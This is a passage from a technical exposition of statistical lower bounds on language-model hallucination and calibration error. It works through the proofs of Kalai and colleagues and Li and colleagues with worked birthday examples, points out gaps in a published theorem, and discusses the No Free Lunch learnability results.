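Kalai and colleagues give a different proof, which removes the large constant and accounts for prompts. They compare generating valid responses with recognising them. A calibrated model must often generate invalid responses if its probabilities are a poor guide to which responses are valid.

In the recognition problem, called Is-It-Valid, a classifier must label each response to a prompt as valid or invalid. For each prompt $x$, let $\mathcal{V}_x$ be the set of valid responses and $\mathcal{E}_x$ the set of plausible but invalid ones. The target distribution gives probability only to valid responses. A fair coin flip determines how each test example is made. On heads, the prompt and response are drawn from the target. On tails, the prompt is drawn from the same distribution of prompts, and the response is chosen uniformly at random from that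 prompt's invalid ones. The classifier's error $\mathrm{err}_{\text{IIV}}$ is the probability that it labels an example wrongly. For birthdays, half of the examples pair a person with a valid response and half with a random wrong date.

Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task. Label a response valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/\min_x|\mathcal{E}_x|$, the threshold in the definition of δ, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then prove that, for every model and every error-free target,

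$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{\max_x |\mathcal{V}_x|}{\min_x |\mathcal{E}_x|} - \delta,$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the model's error rate. The inequality involves no training data and no learning algorithm, and it doesn't require the facts to be random.

The proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately. Write $K = \min_x|\mathcal{E}_x|$ and $k = \max_x|\mathcal{V}_x|$.

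Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are invalid responses that it labels valid. For a prompt of probability $\mu(x)$, the test picks each such response with probability $\mu(x)/(2|\mathcal{E}_x|)$, which is at most $\mu(x)/(2K)$. The model generates it with probability more than $\mu(x)/K$, because its conditional probability is above $1/K$. So each of these responses adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classification error.

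**Below the threshold**, the mistakes are valid responses that the classifier labels invalid. Let $B$ be the set of all prompt-response pairs below the threshold. Valid responses supply half of the test, so these mistakes contribute $p(B)/2$ to the classification error. We need to show that the model generates invalid responses from $B$ with probability close to $p(B)$. By the definition of δ, the model's total probability on $B$ is at least $p(B) - \delta$. Very little of it can belong to valid responses, since each prompt has at most $k$ of them and each has probability at most $1/K$. Hence

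$$\pi(\text{invalid responses in } B) \;\ge\; p(B) - \delta - \frac{k}{K}.$$

Adding the two parts gives the theorem. Only the second part uses calibration. If the target often gives responses to which the model assigns low probability, a model with small δ must also generate such responses often, and nearly all of those it generates are wrong.

### The inequality applied to simple models

Suppose the training data contain the birthdays of 70% of the people in a set of equally common prompts, and nothing about the other 30%. The target always gives the correct date, but "I don't know" also counts as valid. Each prompt has two valid responses and 364 invalid ones, so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The table compares the lower bound with the error rate for five models. For models that guess, the values are averages over the unknown birthdays.

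| Model | $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{IIV}}$ | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every correct date probability 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 1 | 1 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Memorises the 70%; answers "I don't know" for the rest | 0.300 | 0.300 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Memorises the 70%; gives each of 365 dates equal probability for the rest | 0.300 | 0 | 0.295 | 0.299 |
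| Memorises the 70%; picks one date with certainty for the rest | 0.300 | 0.299 | −0.005 | 0.299 |

The model that spreads its guesses evenly is calibrated, and the bound almost equals its error rate. The model that picks a date with certainty makes just as many errors, but it is so badly calibrated that the bound is uninformative. A miscalibrated model can avoid errors, but it won't necessarily do so.

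Most users would probably want the model that memorises what it can and otherwise answers "I don't know". Its δ is 0.3 because the target gives a date for every person, while the model declines to give one for 30% of them. By this measure, answering "I don't know" counts as miscalibration whenever the training data would have contained an answer.

Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, also consider a model that outputs a uniformly random valid statement. It makes no errors, and its δ is zero if there are fewer valid statements than invalid ones. This is consistent with the theorem because the model is also a perfect classifier, so building it requires already knowing which statements are valid.

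### Causes of classification error

A model may be a poor classifier because it is too simple for the task, as well as because data are missing. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. In their example, "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so however much training data it has, it gives the two endings the same probabilities after both prompts and must be wrong at least half the time on average.

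This example uses a version of the theorem in which δ disappears. If each prompt has exactly one valid response, and at least $C$ possible responses in total, then some threshold $t$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{err}_{\text{IIV}}(t).$$

The proof uses a threshold chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so the classifier labels each response valid with the same probability that the model gives it. On average, the valid responses it rejects contribute $\mathrm{err}/2$ to the classification error, and the invalid ones it accepts contribute at most $\mathrm{err}/(2(C-1))$. At least one threshold does no worse than the average, which gives the result.

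In this version, a model can't avoid errors by being miscalibrated, because it has no safe response to give instead. The general theorem needs δ because a prompt may have several valid responses, and a model can put all its probability on "I don't know" even when the target distribution rarely does.

Classification can also be difficult for computational reasons. Suppose each prompt asks for the decryption of a securely encrypted message. No efficient classifier can distinguish correct decryptions from random ones much better than by guessing, so its error is close to 1/2. The inequality then implies that an efficient model with small δ answers nearly every prompt incorrectly, even though each message has a definite decryption.

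### The bound for arbitrary facts

To connect the classification error to the monofact rate, Kalai and colleagues define a model of arbitrary facts. Each prompt $x$ has a set $\mathcal{R}_x$ of possible answers, such as the 365 possible dates for a birthday. The correct answer is drawn uniformly at random from this set, independently of the answers to all other prompts. The target gives the correct answer with probability $\alpha_x$ and "I don't know" with probability $1-\alpha_x$. Some prompts may be far more common than others. For example, Einstein's birthday may come up often, while a private person's appears only in an obituary.

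After training on $N$ examples, let $U$ now be the set of prompts that the data never answered. The relevant missing mass is the probability that a new example from the target answers one of them:

$$\mathrm{MM} = \sum_{x \in U} \mu(x)\,\alpha_x.$$

Examples where the response is "I don't know" contain no information about the correct answer, so they don't count as answers in this definition or in the monofact rate, although they are included in $N$. To adapt the Good–Turing guarantee, Kalai and colleagues treat all these examples as copies of one item, which changes the estimate very little.

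The central step is to show that no learner can classify the responses to unanswered prompts better than a coin flip. The trained model doesn't depend on the correct answers to these prompts, because the data contain no information about them. We can therefore imagine that nature chooses those answers only after training has finished. Suppose the classifier labels $m$ of the $R$ possible answers to a prompt valid. The correct answer is equally likely to be any of the $R$, so the classifier rejects it with probability $1 - m/R$. By the same symmetry, it accepts a random wrong answer with probability $m/R$. Since correct and wrong answers have equal weight here, the expected error is

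$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{m}{R}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{m}{R} = \frac{1}{2},$$

whatever $m$ is. A classifier that accepts every date, one that rejects every date and one that accepts a single favourite all do equally badly. Twice the classification error is therefore at least MM in expectation.

This must also hold with high probability in a single training run. It could fail if a few unanswered prompts held a large share of the missing mass, since the learner might guess those few correctly. But a prompt that common would almost certainly have an answer in the training data. With high probability, each prompt in $U$ appears with an answer at most about $\ln N / N$ of the time under the target distribution. The missing mass is thus either very small or spread over many prompts, so lucky and unlucky guesses nearly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent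 quantities is likely to stray from its mean, makes this precise.

Substituting these results into the general inequality, Kalai and colleagues find that any learning algorithm satisfies, with probability at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_x|\mathcal{E}_x|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $\mathrm{sr}$, for "singleton rate", is their name for the monofact rate. Li and colleagues obtain their result by moving δ to the other side. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, which would leave the monofact rate as the main term.

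For birthdays the second term is 2/364, compared with 300/364 under Kalai and Vempala's theorem at the same confidence. The sampling term is larger, however, at about 0.90 for ten thousand examples, 0.12 for a million and 0.005 for a billion. The bound is therefore of little use for small datasets, even if most of the facts in them occur once. Some of the sampling term comes from rounding rather than real uncertainty. For a million examples, the two sampling errors in the proof add up to about 0.04 before Kalai and colleagues simplify them to a single formula.

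Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a base model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is a fair summary if the first percentage is a share of training examples, not of people. In the ten-sentence corpus above, four of the six people (67%) appear once, but the monofact rate is 40%. The second percentage depends on how common each prompt is, so a model that is wrong about most people can still have a low error rate if prompts about them are rare in the target distribution.

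### A learner that matches the bound

Kalai and colleagues show that this lower bound on a calibrated model's errors cannot be raised much for arbitrary facts. They describe a learner with zero δ and an error rate close to the monofact rate.

The learner memorises the correct answer to every prompt that the data answered. On those prompts it copies the target exactly, giving the correct answer probability $\alpha_x$ and "I don't know" the rest. On the other prompts it also gives "I don't know" probability $1-\alpha_x$, but divides the remaining $\alpha_x$ equally among all the possible answers. (The construction supplies the learner with $\alpha_x$ for every prompt. A real learner would have to estimate it.)

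This learner makes errors only on unanswered prompts, where a fraction $(|\mathcal{R}_x|-1)/|\mathcal{R}_x|$ of its guesses are wrong:

$$\mathrm{err} = \sum_{x\in U}\mu(x)\,\alpha_x\,\frac{|\mathcal{R}_x|-1}{|\mathcal{R}_x|}.$$

For birthdays this is 364/365 of the missing mass. By Good–Turing estimation, with probability at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\le\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{\mathrm{sr}}{\max_x|\mathcal{E}_x| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

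The table gives the resulting limits for birthdays when the monofact rate is 0.2. The lower limit applies to every learner with δ = 0, and the upper limit to the memorise-and-guess learner.

| Training examples | Lower limit on error rate | Upper limit on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none (the formula is negative) | 0.329 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.189 | 0.200 |

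With a billion examples, the two are almost equal. Kalai and Vempala give a similar construction for their setting. Their learner spreads a probability equal to the monofact rate evenly over the unseen factoids and the remaining probability evenly over the seen ones. They acknowledge that it is neither efficient nor a good language model, but it is nearly calibrated and its error rate never exceeds the monofact rate.

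The memorise-and-guess learner has zero δ at every threshold, and zero $\mathrm{Mis}_\infty$, for the same reason as the model that gave ten answers equal probability. On an unanswered prompt, the learner gives every possible answer the same probability, and the total matches the total probability of those answers under the target distribution. Everywhere else, the learner's distribution is identical to the target distribution.

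However, the learner's average total variation distance from the target is not zero. It equals the error rate, as it did for the earlier models that had one correct answer per prompt, and here the error rate is about the monofact rate.

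## The lower bound on calibration error for non-interactive learning

Kalai and colleagues used their inequality to show that a model with a small calibration error must make mistakes. Li and colleagues use it to show that a model that learns from a fixed sample and makes few mistakes must have a large calibration error. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on that error, with the monofact rate as the main term.

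### What the theorem states

For a sample of $N$ examples, Li and colleagues claim that with probability at least $1-\delta'$ the trained model satisfies

$$\mathrm{Cal}(\pi, p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{MFR} - \mathrm{err} - \frac{3e^{-m}}{\delta'} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta')}{N}}.$$

- $\mathrm{Cal}$ is the calibration error, which in the proof means the threshold calibration error δ.
- $\mathrm{MFR}$ is the monofact rate.
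- $\mathrm{err}$ is the error rate, which Li and colleagues write as $\mathrm{Ale}$, for "aleatoric uncertainty".
- $m$ is a "sparsity parameter". The theorem doesn't define it further, but it should be large when wrong answers greatly outnumber valid ones.
- $\delta'$ is the permitted chance of failure, such as 0.01 for 99% confidence. Li and colleagues write δ, and the prime here distinguishes it from the threshold calibration error.

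Aleatoric uncertainty usually means randomness in the thing being predicted, such as a coin toss. Li and colleagues introduce the term in this sense, but their formula measures how often the model is wrong. If the target names each moon of Mars half the time, the answer is random, yet a model that names either moon has an error rate of 0. A model that guesses a person's birthday is almost always wrong, even though the birthday isn't random.

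Li and colleagues write that calibration error persists "even under zero aleatoric uncertainty", meaning even for a model that never gives an invalid response. They also write that a model with zero aleatoric uncertainty "inevitably hallucinates" on facts outside its training data. This contradicts their definition, under which such a model never hallucinates.

A model that never errs is also the case in which the bound is strongest. Moving the error rate to the left-hand side shows why:

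$$\mathrm{Cal} + \mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{MFR} - \text{small terms}.$$

The theorem sets a lower bound on the sum of a model's error rate and its calibration error δ, so a model can meet the bound with either or a mixture of both. If the monofact rate is 0.4 and the small terms are negligible, a model with an error rate of 0.1 must have a calibration error of at least 0.3. With an error rate of 0.25 the minimum falls to 0.15, and at 0.4 or above the theorem requires no calibration error. The memorise-and-guess learner is an example of this last case, with an error rate close to the monofact rate and a δ of 0.

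Interaction doesn't appear in the formula or the proof. Li and colleagues nevertheless infer that using interaction to lower the monofact rate is a principled way to reduce calibration error. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because a lower monofact rate allows a smaller calibration error but doesn't produce one.

### From the 2025 inequality to the monofact rate

In the proof, Lemma 2 relates calibration error to classification error, Lemmas 3 and 4 relate classification error to the monofact rate, and a short final step combines these results.

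Lemma 2 rearranges the inequality that Kalai and colleagues proved by using a language model as a classifier. Exchanging $\mathrm{err}$ and δ gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{\max_x|\mathcal{V}_x|}{\min_x|\mathcal{E}_x|} - \mathrm{err},$$

where $\mathcal{V}_x$ and $\mathcal{E}_x$ are again the valid and invalid responses to prompt $x$.

Li and colleagues repeat the earlier proof here, writing $\mathrm{Cal}$ in place of δ. The proof does not involve a probability of failure at this stage.

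Lemma 3 adapts Good–Turing estimation to data that contain "I don't know" answers. Li and colleagues' text defines a fact seen once as a prompt that appears once without abstention, but their formula also counts appearances with abstention. For a corpus that answers a million different prompts with "I don't know", the formula gives a monofact rate of 1. A model that always answers "I don't know" would match this target perfectly and never err, so the theorem would be false. The definition in the text avoids this contradiction because it gives a monofact rate of 0.

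The same corpus shows a slip in the lemma's definition of missing mass. Li and colleagues first define it as the probability that a new prompt has no answer in the data. In this corpus that probability is 1 and the estimate is 0, the largest possible gap. In Lemma 4 they switch to the definition that Kalai and colleagues use, which also requires the target to answer the prompt. Under that definition, the missing mass is 0 and matches the estimate.

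Lemma 4 then shows that twice the classification error is at least the monofact rate, up to sampling error. It follows the argument of Kalai and colleagues that a classifier does no better than a coin flip on unanswered prompts, and that luck can't change this much because none of those prompts is common. To make "common" exact, let $\mu'(x)$ be the probability that a new example contains prompt $x$ with an answer other than "I don't know", and set

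$$\zeta = \frac{\ln(3N/\delta')}{N}.$$

At most $1/\zeta$ prompts can have $\mu'(x)$ above $\zeta$. Each of these prompts is left unanswered by the sample with probability at most $(1-\zeta)^N \le e^{-\zeta N} = \delta'/(3N)$. Adding these probabilities shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta'/3$, every unanswered prompt has $\mu'(x) \le \zeta$. For a million examples and $\delta' = 0.01$, $\zeta$ is about 0.00002.

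Combining this limit with Hoeffding's inequality, and replacing the missing mass with the monofact rate, gives the lemma:

$$2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{IIV}} \;\ge\; \mathrm{MFR} - \frac{6\ln(3N/\delta')}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Substituting this into Lemma 2 should finish the proof. But the theorem Li and colleagues state has different small terms, and their version of Lemma 4 has an extra factor of 1/2.

### Gaps in the published proof

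The bound in Lemma 2 has the subtracted term $\max_x|\mathcal{V}_x|/\min_x|\mathcal{E}_x|$, while the theorem has $3e^{-m}/\delta'$. Li and colleagues don't show how to derive the second term from the first. The step is harder to reconstruct because $m$ stands for $\min_x|\mathcal{E}_x|$, the smallest number of invalid responses to any prompt, in the proof of Lemma 2.

If $m$ had that meaning in the theorem, the theorem's lower bound on δ would be false. For birthdays, $m$ would be 364, making $3e^{-364}/\delta'$ practically zero. The memorise-and-guess learner's error rate is 364/365 of the missing mass. With a monofact rate of 0.4 and a trillion training examples, the theorem would imply that δ is at least 0.001, but this learner's δ is exactly 0.

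The theorem makes more sense if $m$ is the logarithm of a ratio, like the sparsity parameter $s$ in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) also uses $m$ for the sparsity parameter when it restates their result. If we set $e^{-m} = \max_x|\mathcal{V}_x|/\min_x|\mathcal{E}_x|$, the theorem subtracts $3/\delta'$ times the ratio in Lemma 2. This is valid because subtracting more only weakens a lower bound.

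However, the ratio of valid to invalid responses can weaken the bound a great deal. For birthdays, with two valid responses and 364 invalid ones, the ratio is 0.0055. At 99% confidence the theorem subtracts 300 times this ratio, or 1.65, so the bound is negative for every possible monofact rate. Li and colleagues describe both small terms as negligible for realistic data sizes, but the ratio term doesn't depend on $N$.

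Under weaker assumptions, more data can even make the corresponding term worse. One version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't require unseen factoids to have similar expected probabilities. *Innovation* (2026) gives the order of that version's error term as $Kn/|U|$, where $K$ limits the number of true facts, $n$ is the size of the corpus and $|U|$ is the number of unseen factoids. The bound becomes vacuous once $n$ exceeds $|U|/K - 1$.

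The sampling term has the opposite problem. Lemma 4 subtracts $6\ln(3N/\delta')/\sqrt{N}$, but the theorem subtracts only $\sqrt{6\ln(6/\delta')/N}$. For a million examples at 99% confidence, these terms are about 0.117 and 0.006. Subtracting less gives a stronger bound, so the theorem doesn't follow from the lemma. Rounding in the lemma explains only part of the difference.

Apart from a change of letter, both terms in the theorem are the same as in Kalai and Vempala's result. In their proof, the square root covers only the gap between the monofact rate and the missing mass, and the other term, with its factor $3/\delta'$, covers lucky guesses. In Lemma 4, the sampling term has to cover both. Li and colleagues appear to have followed the 2025 proof through the lemmas and then attached the small terms from the 2024 theorem, where those terms are correct. Rearranging Kalai and Vempala's result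 gives the inequality in Theorem 1, but for their binned miscalibration and for models without prompts.

The extra factor of 1/2 is also a real discrepancy. For each prompt $x$ in the set $U$ of unanswered prompts, Kalai and colleagues define the classifier's error as

$$g_x = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\text{correct answer rejected}] + \text{share of wrong answers accepted}\Big)$$

and show that $\mathrm{err}_{\text{IIV}} \ge \sum_{x\in U}\mu'(x)\,g_x$. Li and colleagues use the same $g_x$ but write $\mathrm{err}_{\text{IIV}} \ge \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x\in U}\mu'(x)\,g_x$, so they halve the error twice. Their inequality is true but too weak for the next line of the proof. It would give $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{IIV}} \ge \mathrm{MFR}/2$ instead of $\mathrm{MFR}$, again ignoring small terms. In the example with a monofact rate of 0.4 and an error rate of 0.1, the lower bound would be 0.1 instead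 of 0.3. Deleting the second 1/2 restores the correct result, so this looks like a copying error.

Li and colleagues also omit the step in which the answers to unanswered prompts are chosen at random after training, which gives $g_x$ its average of 1/2. Because of this step, the probability in the theorem must cover the choice of correct answers as well as the training sample, but they mention only the sample.

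The main terms survive these corrections. Using Lemma 2 as it stands and Lemma 4 without the extra 1/2, we get, with probability at least $1-\delta'$,

$$\delta \;\ge\; \mathrm{MFR} - \mathrm{err} - \frac{2}{\min_x|\mathcal{E}_x|} - \frac{6\ln(3N/\delta')}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

This is the arbitrary-facts theorem of Kalai and colleagues with δ and the error rate exchanged. They had already concluded qualitatively that a language model that makes no errors must have a large δ.

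The table compares the two versions at 99% confidence, with a monofact rate of 0.4 and an error rate of 0.1. Without the small terms, every lower bound would be 0.3.

| Wrong answers per prompt | Training examples | Bound as published | Bound that follows from the lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 364 | 10,000 | none | none |
| 364 | 1,000,000 | none | 0.177 |
| 364 | 1,000,000,000 | none | 0.289 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.237 | none |
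| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.293 | 0.183 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.299 | 0.295 |

The published theorem is weaker than what its lemmas establish for birthdays, but stronger for facts with a million wrong answers, where the difference is unproved for δ. The two versions give almost the same bound when there are a billion examples and many wrong answers, so the errors in the small terms matter little for very large corpora.

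### From one event to a whole distribution

The proof concerns only the event that a response's probability is above the threshold. Li and colleagues use their Lemma 1 to extend the result to the distances in their main definition. The lemma proves the inequalities given earlier between δ, total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence. If δ is at least 0.3, the average total variation distance is also at least 0.3.

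The step to Jensen–Shannon divergence uses Pinsker's inequality. For distributions $P$ and $Q$, this states that

$$\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} \;\ge\; 2\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)^2.$$

If the total variation distance between the model and the target is $d$, each is at distance $d/2$ from their midpoint. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from each to the midpoint. Both are at least $2(d/2)^2 = d^2/2$, so their average is too. The bound also holds for averages over many prompts, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. A total variation distance of 0.3 guarantees only that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at least 0.3²/2, or 0.045.

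That figure assumes natural logarithms. Li and colleagues state elsewhere that their divergence ranges from 0 to 1, which implies logarithms to base 2. Dividing by $\ln 2$ to convert the units raises the guarantee to 0.065. The inequality in Lemma 1 still holds in base 2, but it is looser than necessary.

An example shows how these guarantees compare with actual values. Suppose the prompts ask for the birthdays of so many people that no prompt appears twice in the training data. The target gives the correct date 40% of the time and "I don't know" the other 60%, so the monofact rate, the share of training examples that are facts seen once, is about 0.4. Suppose also that a model answers every new prompt with "I don't know" 90% of the time and divides the remaining 10% equally among 365 dates. Its error rate is then very close to 0.1.

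Only "I don't know" has a probability above the threshold of 1/364. The model gives it 0.9 and the target gives it 0.6, so δ is 0.3.

| Measure | Guaranteed minimum, ignoring small terms | Value for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold calibration error δ | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Average total variation distance | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Average Jensen–Shannon divergence, base 2 | 0.065 | 0.270 |

This model meets the bound on δ exactly, so the bound can't be improved in general. Theorem 1 does not hold as stated if $\mathrm{Cal}$ is Jensen–Shannon divergence, because it would require a divergence of at least 0.3, and the table gives 0.27 for this model. Li and colleagues write that the relation implied by the theorem holds for both distances, but for Jensen–Shannon divergence, their lemma proves only that the divergence is at least half the square of the bound.

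For total variation distance, the theorem understates the truth, because there is no need to subtract the error rate. Consider a prompt that the training data never answered. The target gives the correct date probability $\alpha_x$. The model can't know which date is correct, so the probability it gives to that date averages at most 1/365. The total variation distance on the prompt is at least the difference between these two probabilities. Averaging over prompts and possible birthdays gives

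$$\mathbb{E}[d_{\mathrm{TV}}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\text{missing mass}] - \frac{1}{365}.$$

Since the monofact rate estimates the missing mass, the distance in the example should be at least about 0.4, and it is.

Theorem 1 combines two separate lower bounds. For any model trained on a fixed sample, the expected average total variation distance from the target cannot be much below the missing mass, whether the model guesses or abstains. The model's threshold calibration error can be zero if it makes enough mistakes.

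### How the bound changes with the data

Li and colleagues call their result a "non-vanishing" lower bound. For a given sample, the bound is positive whenever the monofact rate exceeds the sum of the error rate and the small terms. But the monofact rate depends on the number of examples and how they are spread over the prompts.

Their Theorem 2 describes this dependence. Suppose there are $K$ prompts and prompt $i$ has probability $\mu_i$. If every example contains an answer, the expected monofact rate is approximately

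$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MFR}] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad \lambda_i = N\mu_i.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the average number of times prompt $i$ appears in a sample of size $N$, and $\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}$ approximates the chance that it appears exactly once. This chance is a concave function of $\lambda_i$ below 2 and a convex one above 2. More uneven prompt frequencies therefore lower the monofact rate if every $\lambda_i$ is at most 2, and raise it if every $\lambda_i$ is at least 2.

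With 1,000 equally common prompts and 1,000 examples, the expected monofact rate is about 0.37. If half the prompts each appear 1.8 times on average and the other half 0.2 times, the rate falls to 0.23. If the number of examples rises to 5,000, the uneven case has the higher rate. The rate is then 0.007 when all prompts are equally common, and 0.021 when half each appear 7.5 times on average and the other half 2.5 times.

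The fall from 0.37 to 0.007 shows that the bound can vanish quickly as data accumulate. For any fixed distribution over a finite or countable set of prompts, the expected missing mass and the expected monofact rate both tend to zero as the sample grows. The term "non-vanishing" can therefore apply only when the sample size is limited or the supply of new facts grows with the data.

Kalai and Vempala point out that in many power-law distributions a constant fraction of entities appear exactly once, however large the dataset. The monofact rate can still fall as the dataset grows, because its denominator is the number of examples, not the number of distinct entities. Suppose the $i$-th most common prompt has a probability proportional to $1/i^2$. About half of the distinct prompts in any large sample will appear once, but the monofact rate is about 0.007 for 10,000 examples and 0.0007 for a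 million.

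## Assumptions the lower bound depends on

The monofact rate indicates how many facts are missing from the training data, but not whether a learner could infer them. It can also be misleading if the examples aren't independent draws from one distribution. The bound on δ therefore depends on several conditions, and Li and colleagues state only some of them.

### Answers without a pattern

Suppose every training example is an addition problem with its answer, such as "What is 482,913 + 307,558?" There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, so a million random problems contain less than one repeat on average, and the monofact rate is practically 1. A learner that has found the rule for addition gives the correct sum probability 1 on every problem, including the ones it never saw. Its error rate is 0, and δ is also 0 because the learner matches the target exactly.

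Theorem 1 would require a very different value of δ for this learner. At 99% confidence, the published formula gives a δ of at least 0.99, and the version that follows from the lemmas gives at least 0.88.

One step of the proof compares the classifier to a coin flip, which assumes that the training data contain no information about unanswered prompts. This step fails for addition, because a learner can work out every answer. The classifier built from the model then makes no mistakes, and the general inequality gives no positive lower bound on δ.

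This counterexample is not from either paper, but Kalai and colleagues rule it out by assuming random, independent answers. Li and colleagues mention "arbitrary and patternless components" of language only in a remark after the theorem, as an example of what is hard to learn. They do not make the lack of a pattern a condition of the theorem or of Lemma 4, which they claim for any algorithm. Theorem 1 is therefore false as stated, and it needs an explicit condition that the facts are arbitrary.

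A monofact rate computed over a whole corpus will overstate the bound to the extent that the facts seen once follow rules a learner can find. Suppose the overall rate is 0.7, of which 0.5 comes from sums and 0.2 from birthdays. Only the 0.2 from birthdays belongs in the bound, because a learner can find the rule for sums.

### Knowledge the learner needs in advance

Countless rules fit any finite list of sums, so a learner finds addition only if it already favours that rule. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, study what a learner must know in advance to avoid false statements. In their setting, the learner sees $n$ independent outputs from a source that generates only facts, then produces its own distribution. The hallucination rate is the probability that this distribution gives to non-facts. The setting has no prompts and does not require the learner to be calibrated.

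The impossibility theorem concerns "proper" learners, which must choose from a fixed set of models. The proof needs only two models and represents statements as points between 0 and 1. One model generates points uniformly from the left half of this interval, and the other does the same from the right half. In one world, every point in the left half is a fact, but the right half contains only a finite number of facts, scattered at random. In the other world, the halves swap roles. In both worlds, the source draws half its output from each side.

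A model that generates points from the half with scattered facts will practically never hit one, so its hallucination rate is 1. The other model's rate is 0. To choose correctly, the learner must work out which half has only scattered facts, and it can do so only from repeated points, which a finite set eventually produces. Wu and colleagues make the finite set much larger than $2n^2$, which keeps the chance of any repeat below 1/4. Samples without repeats have the same distribution in the two worlds, so the overall sample distributions differ by less than 1/4. To be right at least two-thirds of the time in both worlds, a learner would need them to differ by at least 1/3. In at least one world, it therefore picks the hallucinating model with probability above 1/3.

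A larger sample doesn't help, because for every sample size $n$ some finite set is large enough to hide the difference. The hard samples are those in which every item occurs exactly once, so their monofact rate is 1.

Wu and colleagues summarise their result as showing that learning without hallucination is impossible from training data alone, but this is true only for proper learners. A learner free to output any distribution can replay its training examples at random and never hallucinate, though it never generates anything new. Wu and colleagues therefore ask for a model that rarely hallucinates and is at least as informative as the source, as measured by, for example, entropy or the probability of generating something outside the training data.

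An unrestricted learner can achieve this if it knows a suitable class of candidate fact sets that includes the true one. The class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of statements that the class can divide into facts and non-facts in every possible way. The learner discards each candidate set that leaves out a training example. It then considers the distributions that would rarely hallucinate under any of the remaining candidates, and picks the most informative. With VC dimension $d$, a hallucination rate below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\eta$ takes a sample of order

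$$\frac{d\,\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For some classes, every method needs at least $d/\varepsilon$ examples, up to a constant factor. The procedure is also computationally inefficient in general.

The VC dimension can be small for arithmetic, but for birthdays it grows with the number of people. The two calculations here are not in the paper. A class of 1,000 candidate rules for arithmetic has a VC dimension of at most 9, because labeling ten statements true or false in every possible way takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. For the birthdays of $K$ people, the class of all possible assignments has VC dimension $K$. If we pick one date for each person, any combination of those $K$ statements could be true, but two dates for the same person can't both be true. The guarantee for birthdays therefore needs more examples than there are people.

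Knowing the right class doesn't always help a proper learner. Wu and colleagues give another example with two candidate lists of 100 facts each, which have one statement in common. The source only repeats the shared statement. An unrestricted learner can do the same, but a proper learner must generate uniformly from one list or the other. It has no way to tell which list is correct, and if it chooses wrongly, 99% of its output is false. This seems relevant to real models, since a neural network's architecture limits which distributions it can represent. Wu and colleagues show that proper learning works if the source is informative enough to rule out such cases.

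None of these guarantees concerns calibration. Suppose a source outputs one fact 90% of the time and another 10%, and the learner has identified these as the only two facts. If the learner maximises entropy, it outputs each fact half the time. It never hallucinates, but its total variation distance from the source is 0.4.

### The subtracted error rate

Even when the facts are arbitrary, the bound on δ is uninformative once the error rate reaches the monofact rate, as it does for the memorise-and-guess learner. That learner has a δ of 0 without asking any questions, so the heading of Li and colleagues' theoretical section, "Calibration Error Cannot Vanish without Interaction", is wrong for the quantity in their proof.

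The table below compares four models. As before, the calculations are not from the papers. Each prompt asks for a birthday, and the target always gives the correct date. The training data leave a missing mass of 0.4. All four models have memorised the known dates and differ only on the unanswered prompts. When a model guesses, its values are averages over the unknown birthdays.

| Response to unanswered prompts | Error rate | δ | Average total variation distance |
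|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all 365 dates | 0.399 | 0 | 0.399 |
| "I don't know" half the time, otherwise a random date | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.399 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| One date, with certainty | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.399 |

In the first three rows, the error rate and δ add up to about 0.4, the theorem's lower bound. A developer can lower one and raise the other by changing how often the model abstains.

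The error rate in the bound also includes mistakes not caused by missing facts. Suppose the model that always abstains on unanswered prompts also misremembers some known birthdays, so that it is confidently wrong on 10% of all prompts. Those mistakes raise δ from 0.4 to 0.5, because the model now assigns high probability to wrong dates that have zero probability under the target. But they lower the bound from 0.4 to 0.3. So a weak bound for a model isn't evidence that it is well calibrated.

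### A direct bound on total variation distance

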